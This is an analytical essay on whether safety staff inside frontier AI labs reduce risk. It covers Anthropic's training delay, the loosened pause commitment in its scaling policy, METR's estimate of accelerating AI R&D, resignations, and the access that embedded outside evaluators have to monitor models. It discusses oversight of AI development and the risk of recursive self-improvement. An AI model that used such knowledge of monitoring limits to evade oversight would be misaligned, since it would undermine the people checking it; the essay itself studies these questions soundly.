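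These decisions show that a frontier lab can stop valuable work when something goes wrong, but not that safety staff were the reason. OpenAI's pauses came after public incidents, when regulators and politicians were watching, and a company with no safety researchers might have stopped too. The pauses were also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the public waited at most two months for a newer model.

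Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, though Amodei says no incident caused the delay. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft and raise its alignment standards before training began. It also moved dozens of employees from building new models to security, monitoring and safeguards, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. The delay could continue past January if the safeguards don't improve enough, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026).

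Investors didn't seem to mind. HuffPost Greece reports that Anthropic's shares, which had only recently begun trading, were up 8% at $99. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise fits both the view that a short delay harms a leading company less than its managers fear and the cynical view that caution is good advertising.

### The case against relying on insiders

People who worried about AI founded several of today's leading AI companies. *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors, staff and others the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly saying its policy had changed. It is hard to prove that the leaders gave this impression, but Anthropic's early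 behaviour was consistent with it. In *Core views*, the company said it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but began to deploy it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

By late 2026, Anthropic was speeding up AI development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

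The result is less certain than that interval suggests. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Many of the tasks also have clear answers, unlike much real research. But METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown on 12 September, while METR's review was under way. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model around then and another in the following weeks. This is awkward for Amodei but not quite hypocrisy, because both training runs had presumably started before the essay and he wanted companies to coordinate.

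The size of the November delay also looks different beside METR's estimate. If Anthropic had stopped all progress for six weeks of a year and worked at 1.9 times its old pace for the other 46, its average pace would have been:

1.9 × 46/52 ≈ 1.7 times the old pace

The actual delay affects only pre-training, so it should slow the company by less than that. A lab can delay a training run and still progress much faster than it did a year earlier.

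Anthropic also weakened its promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough for its models. Semafor reported that the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer requires a pause when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The change reflects the usual worry that less careful rivals would pull ahead during a pause. But companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the promise no longer applies when people would most want it to. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the typical leading model stays ahead for about seven weeks, so it is doubtful that any company often has a significant lead.

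The November delay went further than that policy, because Anthropic held back a training run without finding a particular danger. But the delay was voluntary, and Anthropic could choose not to repeat it.

Some insiders have given up on influencing the labs from within. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's main alignment team, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had lost out to products. He then joined Anthropic, so he had lost faith in OpenAI but not in frontier labs in general. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, went further when he quit Anthropic in September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. He accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Anthropic replied that it had always been open about the risks and that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

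Coxon's resignation deserves some weight because he had worked at both companies and, NDTV reported, left before his shares vested. But colleagues who saw the same things and found them acceptable had no reason to publish a statement. Resignations therefore show that some informed people believe the inside strategy has failed, but they can't show how many people believe this.

Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown three days after Coxon's statement. If the resignation influenced him, Coxon may have done more by leaving than by staying. But the essay is long, so Amodei had probably started it before Coxon's statement.

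### How much can outsiders see?

Embedded evaluators are a compromise between working at a lab and working far from one. They study the newest models without building them, and the lab doesn't pay their salaries or give them shares.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic gives outside evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact some information. METR has the highest level, which is close to an employee's access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, each on different terms.

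| Evaluator | What it can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do; six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour; six people for four months | OpenAI approves the staff it can talk to and can withhold information |
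| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Models and documents for checking OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI approves models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these. It can complain publicly about a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed. Employees are encouraged to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds its model architecture, partly because evaluators may also work with its competitors.

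OpenAI's terms are weaker than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks talking to staff matters because it reveals an evaluator's blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that the company expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

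Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that people should welcome the programme, since OpenAI chose credible groups and nobody forced it to, but should also say clearly that it falls short of Altman's promise. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This is a useful protection because readers will at least know what its team could not examine.

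Access doesn't help much without time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement much worse than a person's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

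Outside auditors can also review a company's safety reports, as METR has done for Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too poorly framed to reveal much about the risk.

METR was kinder about the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, later read the November findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A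 company that assesses itself has an obvious incentive to conclude from such evidence that it has not crossed a threshold.

But other people can't fully check METR's work on the acceleration, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this was a drawback, but said that explaining the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, since the details that show how quickly a risk is growing can also be the ones a competitor would most like to have. Outsiders with good access will therefore often know things they can't publish.

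Government institutes have an advantage over both groups because they answer to the public and don't need the labs' business. Britain's AISI has tested unreleased models with their safeguards switched off. But Britain has no frontier AI law requiring companies to hand over models, so AISI depends on their cooperation, as METR and Apollo do. The labs also choose their own embedded evaluators, and none of these outsiders can order a company to stop.

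### Does inside influence outweigh the added speed?

Careful insiders do good if they reduce the risk by more than they increase it through speed. Suppose a careful lab brings dangerous AI forward by *m* months, each extra month of preparation would have removed a share *c* of the remaining risk, and the lab's influence removes a share *b*. The lab reduces the total risk only if:

*b* > 1 − (1 − *c*)^*m*

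The table gives the smallest worthwhile reduction for some invented values.

| Risk removed by each extra month | If the lab speeds AI up by 3 months | If the lab speeds AI up by 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 11% |
| 3% | 9% | 31% |

So a safety-minded lab that barely affects when dangerous AI arrives needs to reduce the risk only modestly to justify itself, but a lab that brings it forward by a year, when every month is valuable, has to remove almost a third of the risk. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers.

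Companies could provide better evidence of their safety staff's influence by keeping dated records of what those staff asked for, what it would have cost, and what managers decided, and by letting embedded evaluators read them. If safety staff often won when a lot of money was at stake, that would be strong evidence that it matters who works at the lab. If they won only after public incidents, outside pressure would be the better explanation. The case for the Race to the Top would be stronger if rivals' internal documents showed that they had adopted a practice because Anthropic had it, rather than because a government had asked.

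Anthropic's effect on the field's speed is harder to measure. METR's estimate shows how fast Anthropic is improving, but not how fast the field would move without Anthropic, because the same researchers could have worked elsewhere. It would help to know how often rivals brought forward a training run, release or funding request in response to one of Anthropic's models.

A smaller test is due in January 2027. Anthropic delayed its next model to meet higher standards for security and alignment, and Amodei said the company might wait longer if progress was too slow. If METR's team can see those standards, it could report whether Anthropic had met them when training began.
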